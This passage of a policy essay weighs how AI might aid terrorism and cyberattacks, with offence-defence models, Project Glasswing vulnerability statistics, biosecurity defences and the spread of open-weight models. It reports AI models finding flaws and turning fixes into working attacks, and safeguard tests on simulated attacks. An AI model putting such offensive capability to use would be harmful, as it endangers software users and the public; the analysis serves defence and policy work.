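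Later groups have done no better with such weapons. In the two decades after the September 2001 attacks, terrorists experimented only with crude versions that killed few people, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future*. The article notes that exaggerated fears of terrorists with such weapons helped lead the United States into the Iraq war. It still expects AI and synthetic biology to enable terrorists to create pathogens, and takes the present warnings more seriously because they come from AI industry leaders instead of politicians. That is a weak reason, because those leaders also benefit when people believe their products are powerful.

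Many terrorists may not want complicated weapons. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* argues that terrorists have historically preferred tools that are cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the American think tank CSIS, expects the effect of AI to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. Guns, improvised explosives and vehicles accounted for over 80 per cent of recorded attacks in the past decade, according to a summary of the CSIS study in Exame's *Uma faca de três gumes* (2026). The summary adds that developing a new weapon is risky because testing it exposes the group to surveillance and infiltration.

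AI itself, however, is cheap, accessible and easy to adapt, so the same preferences give terrorists a reason to use it for the attacks they already carry out. The Newswire article on AI safety draws on interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, who said the group had used leading AI systems since 2023 to improve its weapons, develop tactics, study failed attacks and hide its operations. "Trial and error can kill you," a former commander said. "AI gives you accuracy." Former members may exaggerate or misremember, and the article acknowledges that none of these uses has amounted to a mass-casualty catastrophe. But their accounts describe AI reducing several of the costs in the first table at once, for a group that already has weapons, recruits and territory.

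The history of terrorism is therefore better evidence of what terrorists choose to do than of what they could do. Nearly all terrorists have had aims short of mass destruction, so their record gives little reassurance about the apocalyptic few, who may accept a complicated method if it could cause mass destruction.

### Weapons nobody has invented

All of this evidence concerns attacks that people already know how to carry out, at least in outline. AI might also help someone invent a weapon that is easier to make than any existing one. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI that speeds up research could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a few years, and that this progress might include new weapons of mass destruction.

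Generous and colleagues give examples of how far AI has already exceeded expectations in some fields. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of predictions for the most complex proteins rose from about 14 to 32 per cent. At that rate, researchers would have had to wait until the 2070s for the accuracy that AlphaFold achieved a few years later. In materials science, AI found nearly 400,000 new stable compounds. Researchers had been finding about 2,500 a year, a rate at which the same discoveries would have taken over 150 years.

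These examples are about predictions. A chemist can use a list of stable compounds to see what could exist, but somebody still has to make each compound and find out what it does. A new weapon would similarly need prototypes and tests, some of which would fail. If the design required unusual components, the inventor would also need suppliers who could make them and wouldn't ask what they were for. AI can work on thousands of designs at once, but it doesn't shorten a month-long experiment, and a small group can run only a few. These obstacles would slow down a terrorist much more than a state with its own laboratories and factories.

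Better simulation could remove some of them. Generous and colleagues mention a weather model that runs 45,000 times faster than traditional methods, and much of modern weapons design relies on similarly complex physical simulations. Where a simulation is accurate enough to replace an experiment, checking becomes quick and their argument about a thousand candidates applies again. But a simulation has to be tested against real measurements before anyone can trust it, and for an entirely new technology those measurements may not exist.

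Once a state or company had done the difficult work, other people would need only the finished method, which might be simple. Bostrom's "easy nukes" could arise this way, and practical obstacles would offer little protection if the method used common materials.

Nobody knows how likely such an invention is. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that analysts have not anticipated many of the risks from frontier AI, so they cannot assign probabilities to them. They also warn of the "Lucretius problem", the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. This objection applies to evidence from Aum Shinrikyo's failures, which show how hard it was to make a particular kind of weapon in the early 1990s. Carpenter and colleagues propose generating and refining catastrophic scenarios systematically. This can widen the range of dangers that people consider,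 but imagining a weapon in detail does not make it more likely to be possible.

### Predictions that could fail

Surveys of experts do not settle how large the danger is. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. On average, the experts gave AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, or losses of more than $100 billion, which a cyberattack might cause without killing anyone. The experts put the chance of catastrophe above 5 per cent for all 24 risks, which suggests that some chose small round numbers for things they could not estimate. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as a summary of expert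 belief, not as real-world frequencies.

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, an October 2026 paper by four researchers for Harvard's Belfer Center, makes nine falsifiable predictions. The computer scientist Stephen Casper, one of the four, described some of the group's expectations to the Harvard Gazette. They count a terrorist attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. They expect AI to contribute through a cyber, biological or chemical attack, and they expect the model involved to be either open-weight or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards.

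Casper thinks such an event will happen eventually, and that there are credible risks within months or a year or two, if not already. He is less certain about biology and chemistry, where researchers publish less and no major incident has occurred. In computer security, he says an open model with the hacking skills of Mythos might appear around Christmas 2026, because open models have stayed about six months behind closed ones.

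These predictions matter to both sides of the debate over access. If the first major attack involves an open model, supporters of restriction will have the example they now lack. If it involves a closed model with strong safeguards, the case for relying on developers to control access will be weaker and the case for resilience stronger. Sceptics would be right to point out that 50 deaths fall far short of mass destruction, and that terrorists have killed many more people without AI. Investigators would therefore have to establish what the model contributed. If an attacker asked a chatbot for advice and then did what any manual recommends, the attack would meet a loose definition of "AI-enabled" but would not be evidence that AI had made it easier.

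The absence of an attack would also be evidence, at least in computer security. If open models as capable as Mythos circulated for two years and no terrorist used one to do a billion dollars of damage, it would be reasonable to conclude that defences, practical obstacles or a lack of interest were preventing such attacks. Two years without an attack would be much weaker evidence in biology, where attempts are rare anyway.

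## Can defence keep pace with attack?

A tool that makes attacks easier does not necessarily make successful attacks more common, because defenders can use it too. The offence-defence balance is the relative advantage of attackers and defenders, given each side's technology and resources. If AI keeps that balance roughly the same or shifts it towards defenders, wide access is much safer than one would expect from the growing number of potential attackers.

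### How the balance changes with scale

Political scientists first used the offence-defence balance to study wars over territory, and often expressed it as a ratio of costs. If a state must spend $3 million on its army to defeat a neighbour that spends $1 million on defence, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that using a single ratio assumes it stays the same at every level of spending, so that $6 million would be just enough to defeat $2 million. They argue that the ratio often changes as both sides spend more, even if neither gets a better weapon.

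They give the example of a defender who builds a wall along a border. Attackers can go round a wall that covers only half the border, so a wall along the whole border is worth far more than twice as much. When Germany invaded France in 1940, it went round the Maginot Line, a string of fortifications that France had not extended along the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost.

Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in simple models of ground invasions and of searches for software flaws. When both sides invest little, further investment by both helps the attacker, who can concentrate on gaps in the defence. Once defenders can cover nearly everything, further investment by both helps the defender. AI that lowers the cost of searching code has much the same effect as a large increase in both sides' budgets, so it could favour attackers for a time and defenders later.

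This pattern appears if four conditions hold:

- Full protection at any one point defeats an attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully protect every point.
- With less investment, some points are left weakly protected and the attacker can exploit them.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and does real damage if it succeeds at even one.

Missile attacks on a ship probably fail to meet the second condition. As an invented example, suppose the ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting. Of ten missiles, two get through on average. If both sides fire ten times as many, 20 get through, and the attacker's advantage keeps growing with scale. The ship could reverse this only by firing so many interceptors that they would get in one another's way.

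Researchers disagree on whether the balance between attack and defence refers to the cost of an attack, the damage it does, or how tempting it is to strike first. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance and the Character of Cyber Conflict* (2025) concludes that asking which side is ahead is probably not very useful, since the goal is to help defenders either way. That is reasonable advice for someone choosing which security research to fund, but a developer deciding whether to publish a model still needs to know whether attackers or defenders would gain more from it.

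Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examine the similar question of whether to publish AI research that people could misuse. They consider, among other factors, whether adequate defences are possible and whether attackers would discover the knowledge anyway. Publishing a software flaw often favours defenders, because the maker can usually fix it and criminals might have found it on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that AI researchers have borrowed this conclusion from computer security without checking that it applies to their field. Both factors would weigh against publishing a method for causing a pandemic, since few attackers could discover it alone and there might be no fix.

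### A hundred flaws

A program with 100 unknown flaws illustrates Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software. Attackers and defenders search the program independently, and each side finds a fraction *f* of the flaws. The defenders fix every flaw they find, so the attackers can use only the flaws they found and the defenders missed, which number 100*f*(1 − *f*).

This assumes that every user installs every fix. If each fix is installed on only 70 per cent of systems, a flaw that both sides found still works against the other 30 per cent. The average number of usable flaws per system is then 100*f*(1 − 0.7*f).

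| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if everyone installs the fixes | Usable flaws if 70% install them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.3 |
| 50% | 25 | 32.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 33.3 |
| 99% | 1 | 30.4 |
| 100% | 0 | 30 |

In the middle column, better tools help attackers until each side finds half of the flaws, and help defenders after that. In the last column, the later benefit to defenders almost disappears. Even a perfect search leaves 30 usable flaws, because a fix protects only those who install it. Once each side finds 99 per cent of the flaws, installation rather than discovery limits defence. Finding the last 1 per cent removes less than half a usable flaw per system, while raising installation from 70 to 80 per cent removes about ten.

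The model overstates the attackers' advantage in one respect. If both sides use similar AI, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and defenders can fix the ones they find. But programmers keep writing new code with new flaws, and attackers can compare a program before and after an update to learn which flaws the update fixed. If they do this with every fix, the number of usable flaws in the first row rises from 9.3 to 12.

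Even a low average number of usable flaws can be a serious danger, because an attacker may need only one. If each side finds 99 per cent of the flaws and everyone installs the fixes, there is still a 63 per cent chance that at least one usable flaw remains.

The same arithmetic shows the value of a head start. If defenders have used a restricted model to find 90 per cent of the flaws while attackers with older tools have found 10 per cent, attackers can use 3.7 flaws on an average system. When attackers get an equally good model, that number rises to 33, or to only 13 if defenders have used the adaptation buffer to raise patch installation to 95 per cent.

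Pilz and colleagues observe that when performance in a field nears its ceiling, the leading developers have little or no advantage left to use for defence. The outcome then depends on whether the capability favours attackers or defenders.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic began a large practical test called Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in model usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

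After about a month, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws it rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

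Mozilla could fix its flaws quickly because it controls its own code and sends updates directly to its users. Google has the same advantage. When an unreleased Claude model later found weaknesses in Chrome, Google assigned them 62 tracking numbers and patched them, according to Anthropic's account in Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari*. Companies like these come closest to the favourable end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model.

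Open-source software is much harder to fix, because its maintainers are often volunteers and other people's products depend on their code. Anthropic has scanned open-source projects itself, and it has outside security firms check many of the results before it reports flaws to the maintainers. The November figures below come from Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), and the May figures come from Anthropic's first update and the Cloud Security Alliance.

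| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Patched as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, Claude models found about 28 new candidate flaws for every flaw that maintainers patched. At the same pace, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the flaws that Anthropic had already reported by November. Anthropic says human checking limits how fast it can report flaws, and warns that a patch may not be widely installed after maintainers release it. Patches protect only the systems that install them, and the table does not track installation.

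In May, serious bugs took an average of two weeks to patch. That average presumably leaves out bugs that were still unpatched, so it may understate the delay. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly overstretched, and some asked it to report bugs more slowly. By contrast, companies using a generally available Claude model on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

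The partners' own results are larger but harder to check. They found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Including Anthropic's open-source results, more than 33,000 flaws have been rated high or critical. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) adds that organisations had released over 9,300 patches, equal to about 7 per cent of the number of flaws the partners found. This ratio is an imperfect measure of progress, since one patch can fix several flaws and many minor flaws may never need fixing. The figures come from only 33 organisations. Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times higher, assuming that partners who did not answer its survey had fairly similar results.

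### Disputes about the Glasswing figures

Anthropic also publishes a ledger of individual findings alongside its dashboard. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, found only 217 findings marked as fixed in the ledger in November, compared with 629 on the dashboard. The ledger had gained just 15 fixes in the preceding two months. Some of the difference may arise because Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches. By either count, most of the reported flaws remain unfixed.

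VulnCheck also doubts that the flaws are as serious as Anthropic suggested. In September its researcher Patrick Garrity compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, but the maintainers agreed for only 51.3 per cent (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service because they did not describe vulnerabilities. Of the rest, six described low-severity flaws and nine were awaiting a decision.

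False or trivial reports slow the defence, because the same few people have to read them. If a maintainer has time for 20 reports a month and half are worthless, a tool that doubles the number of reports will not increase the number of fixes. It may lead to fewer fixes unless the maintainer can tell in advance which reports matter.

VulnCheck found evidence that attackers had used two of 442 officially catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. It takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But a successful restriction would also produce a low number, since its purpose was to get flaws fixed before attackers had a comparable model. The count alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

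The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust its figures without seeing the details. Publishing details of unfixed flaws would help attackers, so Anthropic has a reason to withhold them. But Anthropic also sells the model, and VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so both have a commercial interest in how people judge the project. They agree that finding flaws has become much easier and that people are struggling to process the results.

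### The race to install fixes

Software companies usually disclose a flaw 90 days after someone reports it, or about 45 days after releasing a fix if that comes sooner. This gives users time to update before attackers learn the details, but it works less well when attackers can analyse a fix in hours.

Attackers were already getting faster before Mythos. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated that the average time between the release of a fix and the first attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Defenders were much slower. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* studied flaws in the devices that connect an organisation's network to the internet, which attackers often target. Organisations fully fixed only about 54 per cent of these flaws over the year, and took a median of 32 days. The model of 100 flaws assumes that 70 per cent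 of fixes are installed, which may be generous. At 54 per cent, an almost perfect search by both sides would leave 46 usable flaws.

An attacker who gets in through an unfixed flaw still has to move through the network undetected. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models an attacker who has to get past a series of defences before the defender detects the attack. It finds that small changes in the relative speed of attacker and defender greatly change how many attacks the defender can withstand.

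In a simplified model, a network has ten layers of defence, and at each layer the attacker is as likely to get through as to set off an alarm that ends the attack. About one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. If AI doubles the attacker's speed and detection stays the same, the chance of passing each layer rises from a half to two thirds, and about one attempt in 58 succeeds. The defender would need about 17 layers to restore the original protection. If detection became twice as fast and the attacker's speed stayed the same, only about one attempt in 59,000 would succeed.

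Defenders can also slow the attacker down. They can require a person to approve risky actions, limit how quickly data leaves the network, and lock accounts after suspicious behaviour. These measures do not require a frontier model, and they work against attacks that exploit flaws the defenders have not found. Organisations often leave them out because they also slow down legitimate work. Attackers who want to stay hidden may move slowly anyway, so a faster model does not always make their attacks faster.

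### Why biology is different

A software company can send the same fix to a million computers at almost no cost. Defenders against a pathogen have to manufacture and deliver every dose of a vaccine, while the pathogen copies itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage. Garfinkel and Dafoe list pathogens among the cases they leave for later research.

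These conditions help explain why biology is harder to defend. Each person is a possible point of attack, and neither a vaccine nor a mask protects everyone who uses it. Protecting everyone would take billions of physical products, but defenders do not have to protect everyone. An outbreak shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, so enough protection can stop the disease from reaching unprotected people.

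Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If 70 per cent of people are completely protected, each infected person infects only 0.9 others on average, and the outbreak dies out. If each would normally infect six, the average with the same coverage is 1.8, and the outbreak keeps growing. To stop that outbreak, the measures together have to prevent more than five in every six infections.

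The main defences work at different stages and take very different times to prepare.

| Defence | Can it work against an unknown pathogen? | How quickly it can help |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Partly, since most checks compare an order with known dangers | Before an attack, whenever someone places an order |
| Early detection | Yes, if laboratories read all the genetic material in a sample | Days after collecting the sample |
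| Protective equipment | Yes, if the pathogen spreads through the air | Immediately from a stockpile, but months if factories have to expand |
| Cleaner indoor air | Yes, if the pathogen spreads through the air | Immediately where the equipment is already running, but years to fit it widely |
| Vaccines | Usually not, because developers need to know the target | Nearly 11 months for the first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine |

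**Synthesis screening.** Companies that make DNA to order can check both the sequence and the customer, and many large suppliers already do this voluntarily. A 2024 US framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, but in May 2025 an executive order directed officials to revise or replace it. Because software can do most of the checking quickly, a government could extend screening sooner than any other biological defence. Its value depends on how many suppliers screen, since an attacker can look for one that doesn't. It also can't contain an outbreak that has already started.

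**Early detection.** During the Covid-19 pandemic, many countries began to test sewage for the virus, which can reveal an outbreak before hospitals fill. Most such programmes look for particular diseases. Sequencing everything in a sample can also reveal an unfamiliar pathogen, but it costs more, and someone has to recognise the dangerous sequences among a huge amount of harmless genetic material. AI may help with that, but earlier warning is useful only if people can act on it.

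If infections double every three days, detecting an outbreak at 100 cases instead of 1,000 gains about ten days. From 1,000 cases, the same growth would produce about a million after a month and a billion after two, although it would slow down as people changed their behaviour and became immune. A vaccine that arrived after 100 days would come too late to prevent most infections. If masks and cleaner air lengthened the doubling time to 15 days, there would be only about 100,000 cases by day 100, and the vaccine could still protect almost everyone.

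**Protective equipment.** A well-fitted respirator protects its wearer against airborne pathogens that nobody has identified yet. In March 2020 the United States national stockpile held about 12 million N95 respirators, while health officials estimated that the country could need 3.5 billion in a year. Reusable respirators with replaceable filters would reduce the number required, because each can last for months or longer. Governments could buy them before an emergency, first for the staff who run hospitals, power stations and food supplies. The respirators would still have to fit, and many people dislike wearing them.

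**Cleaner indoor air.** Ventilation and filters remove airborne particles, and certain ultraviolet lamps inactivate microbes. In a 2022 test, lamps using far-UVC, a short-wavelength ultraviolet light, reduced airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by 98 per cent. It is less certain how much infection they would prevent in an ordinary building, where people also stand close together and share meals. In 2023 ASHRAE, an American engineering society, published a standard for controlling infectious aerosols, which gives builders a target. The equipment would protect people without requiring them to change their behaviour, but millions of building owners would have to pay for it.

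**Rapid vaccines.** Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and a volunteer received the first dose of a trial vaccine in mid-March. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine in early December. Trials and production therefore took up most of the time, and AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved weeks at most. Meeting the 100-day target would be a great improvement, though Esvelt considers it too slow. Governments can get closer to it by preparing vaccine designs for whole families of viruses, running early trials in advance and keeping factories ready.

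These measures support one another, and most of them work whether or not AI helped the attacker. But installing filters in a million buildings is physical work that a frontier model cannot do, so delaying a model's release strengthens these defences only if governments use the time to buy and build them.

### History as evidence

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technology, expects defence to keep up. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023), he argues that enormous changes in technology have had little effect on the balance between attack and defence. Computer security did not collapse as computers became vastly more powerful and numerous, and deaths in war show no lasting upward trend over several centuries despite far deadlier weapons. New tools usually reach both sides, and people who face a greater threat work harder to counter it.

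This is a reasonable starting point for ordinary cybercrime, because attacks are frequent, each does limited damage, and the average loss is close to what a policymaker wants to know. Predictions that a new hacking tool would bring down the internet have been wrong before.

But stable losses do not prove that the balance between attack and defence is stable. If defenders must spend ten times as much to keep losses the same, the technology has favoured attackers. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance and the Character of Cyber Conflict* notes that some people take faster growth in defensive spending as evidence of such a shift, although estimates of the costs vary widely. The balance has also shifted sharply at times. Before the First World War, European powers did not realise how much machine guns and barbed wire would favour defenders, and expected a much shorter war.

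The larger difficulty is that past averages are a poor guide to very rare events. Suppose technology creates a constant 0.1 per cent annual chance of an attack that devastates civilisation. Civilisation would have a 55 per cent chance of avoiding one for 600 years. The historical record would then look reassuring, even though the risk over the next century would be almost 10 per cent. The record may also understate the risk because people who suffered such an attack might not survive to record it.

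Tabarrok's evidence therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that AI will make routine attacks much more damaging. The evidence is much less relevant to a type-1 vulnerability, where a single failure is enough to cause catastrophe. Someone who fears such a vulnerability still has to give specific reasons to expect one. In biology, the strongest reasons are that pathogens replicate themselves and that defences take time to make and distribute.

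### Who receives the defence

A national average can hide large differences between organisations. In the model of 100 flaws, suppose that half of all systems belong to large companies that install 95 per cent of fixes, and half belong to schools, small hospitals and others that install 45 per cent. The average installation rate is still 70 per cent. If attackers and defenders each find 90 per cent of the flaws, attackers can use about 13 flaws against a large company's system and about 54 against a small organisation's.

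*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) studies organisations that lag behind in security. It warns that hopeful results about defence, including Garfinkel and Dafoe's, depend on companies investing in it. If attackers invest and a defender does not, the attackers gain, even if defence would have worked with enough money. A school that cannot afford a security specialist may never reach the level of investment at which defenders start to benefit.

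Suppliers can close some of the gap between large and small organisations by sending out fixes automatically. The gap is widest for equipment that the organisation has to update itself, such as an old server or a hospital scanner that staff cannot easily switch off. It is also wide for products whose makers have gone out of business or stopped issuing fixes.

Access to the best models is becoming less exclusive. In October 2026 Anthropic merged Glasswing into a programme with three levels of access. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), operators of critical infrastructure, small security firms, open-source maintainers and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply for the lowest level, and Anthropic aims to answer within days. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says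 the models available to everyone block most cybersecurity work.

The lowest level is still much more limited than the next one, which allows authorised simulated attacks but excludes individual researchers. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on complex attacks under each set of rules. At the lowest level, the safeguards interrupted 46 of 50 attempts and the other four succeeded. At the next level, they interrupted none and the model completed 34. A volunteer maintainer can therefore use the model to confirm that a flaw is real, but will usually need a larger organisation to test how a whole system withstands an attack.

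Access alone does not give organisations the staff or time to install fixes. Glasswing's initial budget offered up to 25 times as much in model credits as in donations to open-source security groups. In the example above, raising the installation rate at the small organisations from 45 to 75 per cent would remove about 24 usable flaws from each of their systems, even if nobody found any new flaws, compared with about four per system from raising the rate at the large companies from 95 to 100 per cent.

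## How long can a restriction hold?

Small utilities may need months to install fixes, and fitting air-cleaning equipment in most public buildings would take years. Whether a restriction on AI can last that long depends first on what it covers. Restricting the most capable models at any given time is much easier than permanently restricting a fixed level of ability.

### Moving and fixed targets

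If a government inspects the five most expensive training runs each year, the runs it inspects will change as AI advances, but the companies behind them will still be large and easy to find. A rule meant to keep terrorists from getting expert help with virology is harder to sustain because it covers a fixed level of AI skill, which gets cheaper to reach every year. As in Toner's thought experiment about a bomb that needs less and less uranium, inspections to enforce such a rule would become more invasive and less effective.

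*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) estimates the computing power needed for AI-driven disinformation, voice-cloning fraud and similar campaigns. Ten older data-centre chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for any of them. Ordinary work such as predicting protein structures or transcribing customers' calls needed more computing power, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop that work. Puri assumes that fairly small models are good enough for these campaigns, which is not fully proven, and none of the campaigns would cause mass destruction. But the same overlap would arise for a more dangerous capability once it ran on cheap hardware.

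Leads at the frontier are short. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, on which a model scores 50 per cent on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. In late 2025 the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, and the frontier was rising by about 0.55 units a year, so the tenth-best model was only four or five months behind the best. This weakens the argument some people make that the frontier still matters because defenders with the best model can beat attackers with an older one, though Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases.

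### How fast the cost falls

Suppose that the first model with a dangerous capability costs *C* to train, and that the cost of matching it falls by a factor of *r* every year. After *t* years the cost is *C* ÷ *r*^*t*. Someone with a budget of *B* can afford the model when the cost has fallen to *B*, which happens after

*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) ÷ ln(*r*) years.

If the first model costs $100 million and the budget is $100,000, the cost has to fall by a factor of 1,000. At *r* = 3, that takes ln 1,000 ÷ ln 3, or about 6.3 years.

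Estimates of *r* differ widely. A 2024 paper led by Anson Ho, of the research organisation Epoch AI, put it at about 3. It used data from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher works, examined models from 2023 to 2025 and included the benefits of later training stages. Its estimate was 16 or 60, depending on how the results were averaged. Epoch AI's newsletter article *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10.

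| Yearly fall in cost (*r*) | Where the figure comes from | Years until $100,000 is enough | Years until $10 million is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The 2024 paper, pre-training only | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| 6 | An illustrative value between the estimates | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| 10 | Epoch AI's newsletter | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 1.7 | 0.6 |

MIRI took a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, it found the models that had reached it with less computing power than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. One line implies that the computing power needed halves in a year, while another implies that it falls by a factor of almost 30,000. Some of the lines are based on only two models.

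Critics who discussed the result online pointed out that developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is. Many recent models also do more computation per answer, so some of the computation has moved from training a model to running it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* accepts much of this and gives an overall estimate of a factor of 20 per year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. In the example, that interval corresponds to between about 16 months and ten years. One critic, who called the method unreliable, still predicted that the computing power needed for a particular score would fall by a factor of about 13 in the following year.

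The newsletter's 80 per cent interval is 2 to 50, and its author calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". The published estimates it collects range from 1.1 to 300, so planning around any single row of the table would be a mistake. A government that needs six years to prepare can expect to get them only if the slowest of these estimates is right.

All of these rates describe computing power, but the formula uses cost in money. Chips also get cheaper, so the cost in money falls somewhat faster. If a dollar bought 1.4 times as much computing power each year (an invented figure), a rate of 3 would become 4.2, and the 6.3 years would shrink to 4.8.

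Other omitted factors would make the wait longer. A small group needs skilled engineers and good data as well as money, and some improved methods work best with a lot of computing power. The newsletter describes experiments with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at a small scale, and its advantage grew to 26 times with 30 times as much computing power. Both scales were tiny by current standards. If the pattern holds at larger scales, a group with $100,000 would gain less from such an advance than the well-funded developers whose models supply most of the data.

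### Somebody else pays for the training

An attacker doesn't have to train a model if another developer publishes the weights of a comparable one, because the attacker can download them for free. How long a restriction lasts therefore usually depends on the budget of the best-funded developer willing to publish. The last column of the table shows how much sooner a developer with $10 million could match the original, and some developers have far larger budgets.

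For example, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, though it calls this figure speculative. Less than six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K2.5, which by Epoch's figures took less than a tenth as many. On Epoch's capabilities index, which uses Ho and colleagues' method with a different scale, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 and GPT-5 scored 150.

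Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. To calculate this, Epoch took the best open model available on each day and found the latest date on which no closed model had been clearly better. A stricter test, which requires the open model to have the higher estimated score, gives six months. An earlier analysis found an average lag of three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data that put the gap between four and eight months.

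Epoch thinks its figure may understate how far open models lag. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. Companies also keep some of their most capable closed models unreleased. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as the public ones suggest. If the same correction applied to Epoch's average, the lag would be nearly eight months.

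An average over many skills is a poor guide to any particular danger, so UK AISI measured hacking separately. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as closed models from February. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it got only as far as a closed model from the previous November.

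UK AISI warns against using these results to draw conclusions about other capabilities, or to predict whether open models will match the large improvements that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought in April 2026. Later evidence is mixed. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, UK AISI and its American counterpart found Moonshot's next major model better than GLM-5.2 at offensive hacking but far behind the leading American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at six to seven months, based on the newer GLM-5.3. The gap may have widened after April, or UK AISI's and Epoch AI's tests may differ.

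Even a model that trails by half a year can be dangerous. Epoch reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received them, for roughly $1,000 each. None of these figures measures the practical laboratory help that would matter most to someone trying to start a pandemic.

An attacker still has to run a published model, but this soon becomes easy. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched frontier performance within a year. Larger open models are also cheap to rent. UK AISI calculated that one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with either of two Claude models. The same amount of text would cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

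### Other ways a capability can spread

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the capability at once, however much the model cost to train. This makes long restrictions much less certain than the formula implies. Suppose competitors would need 6.3 years to reproduce a model, but each year there is a 10 per cent chance that someone steals the weights and publishes them. The restriction then has only about an even chance of lasting that long.

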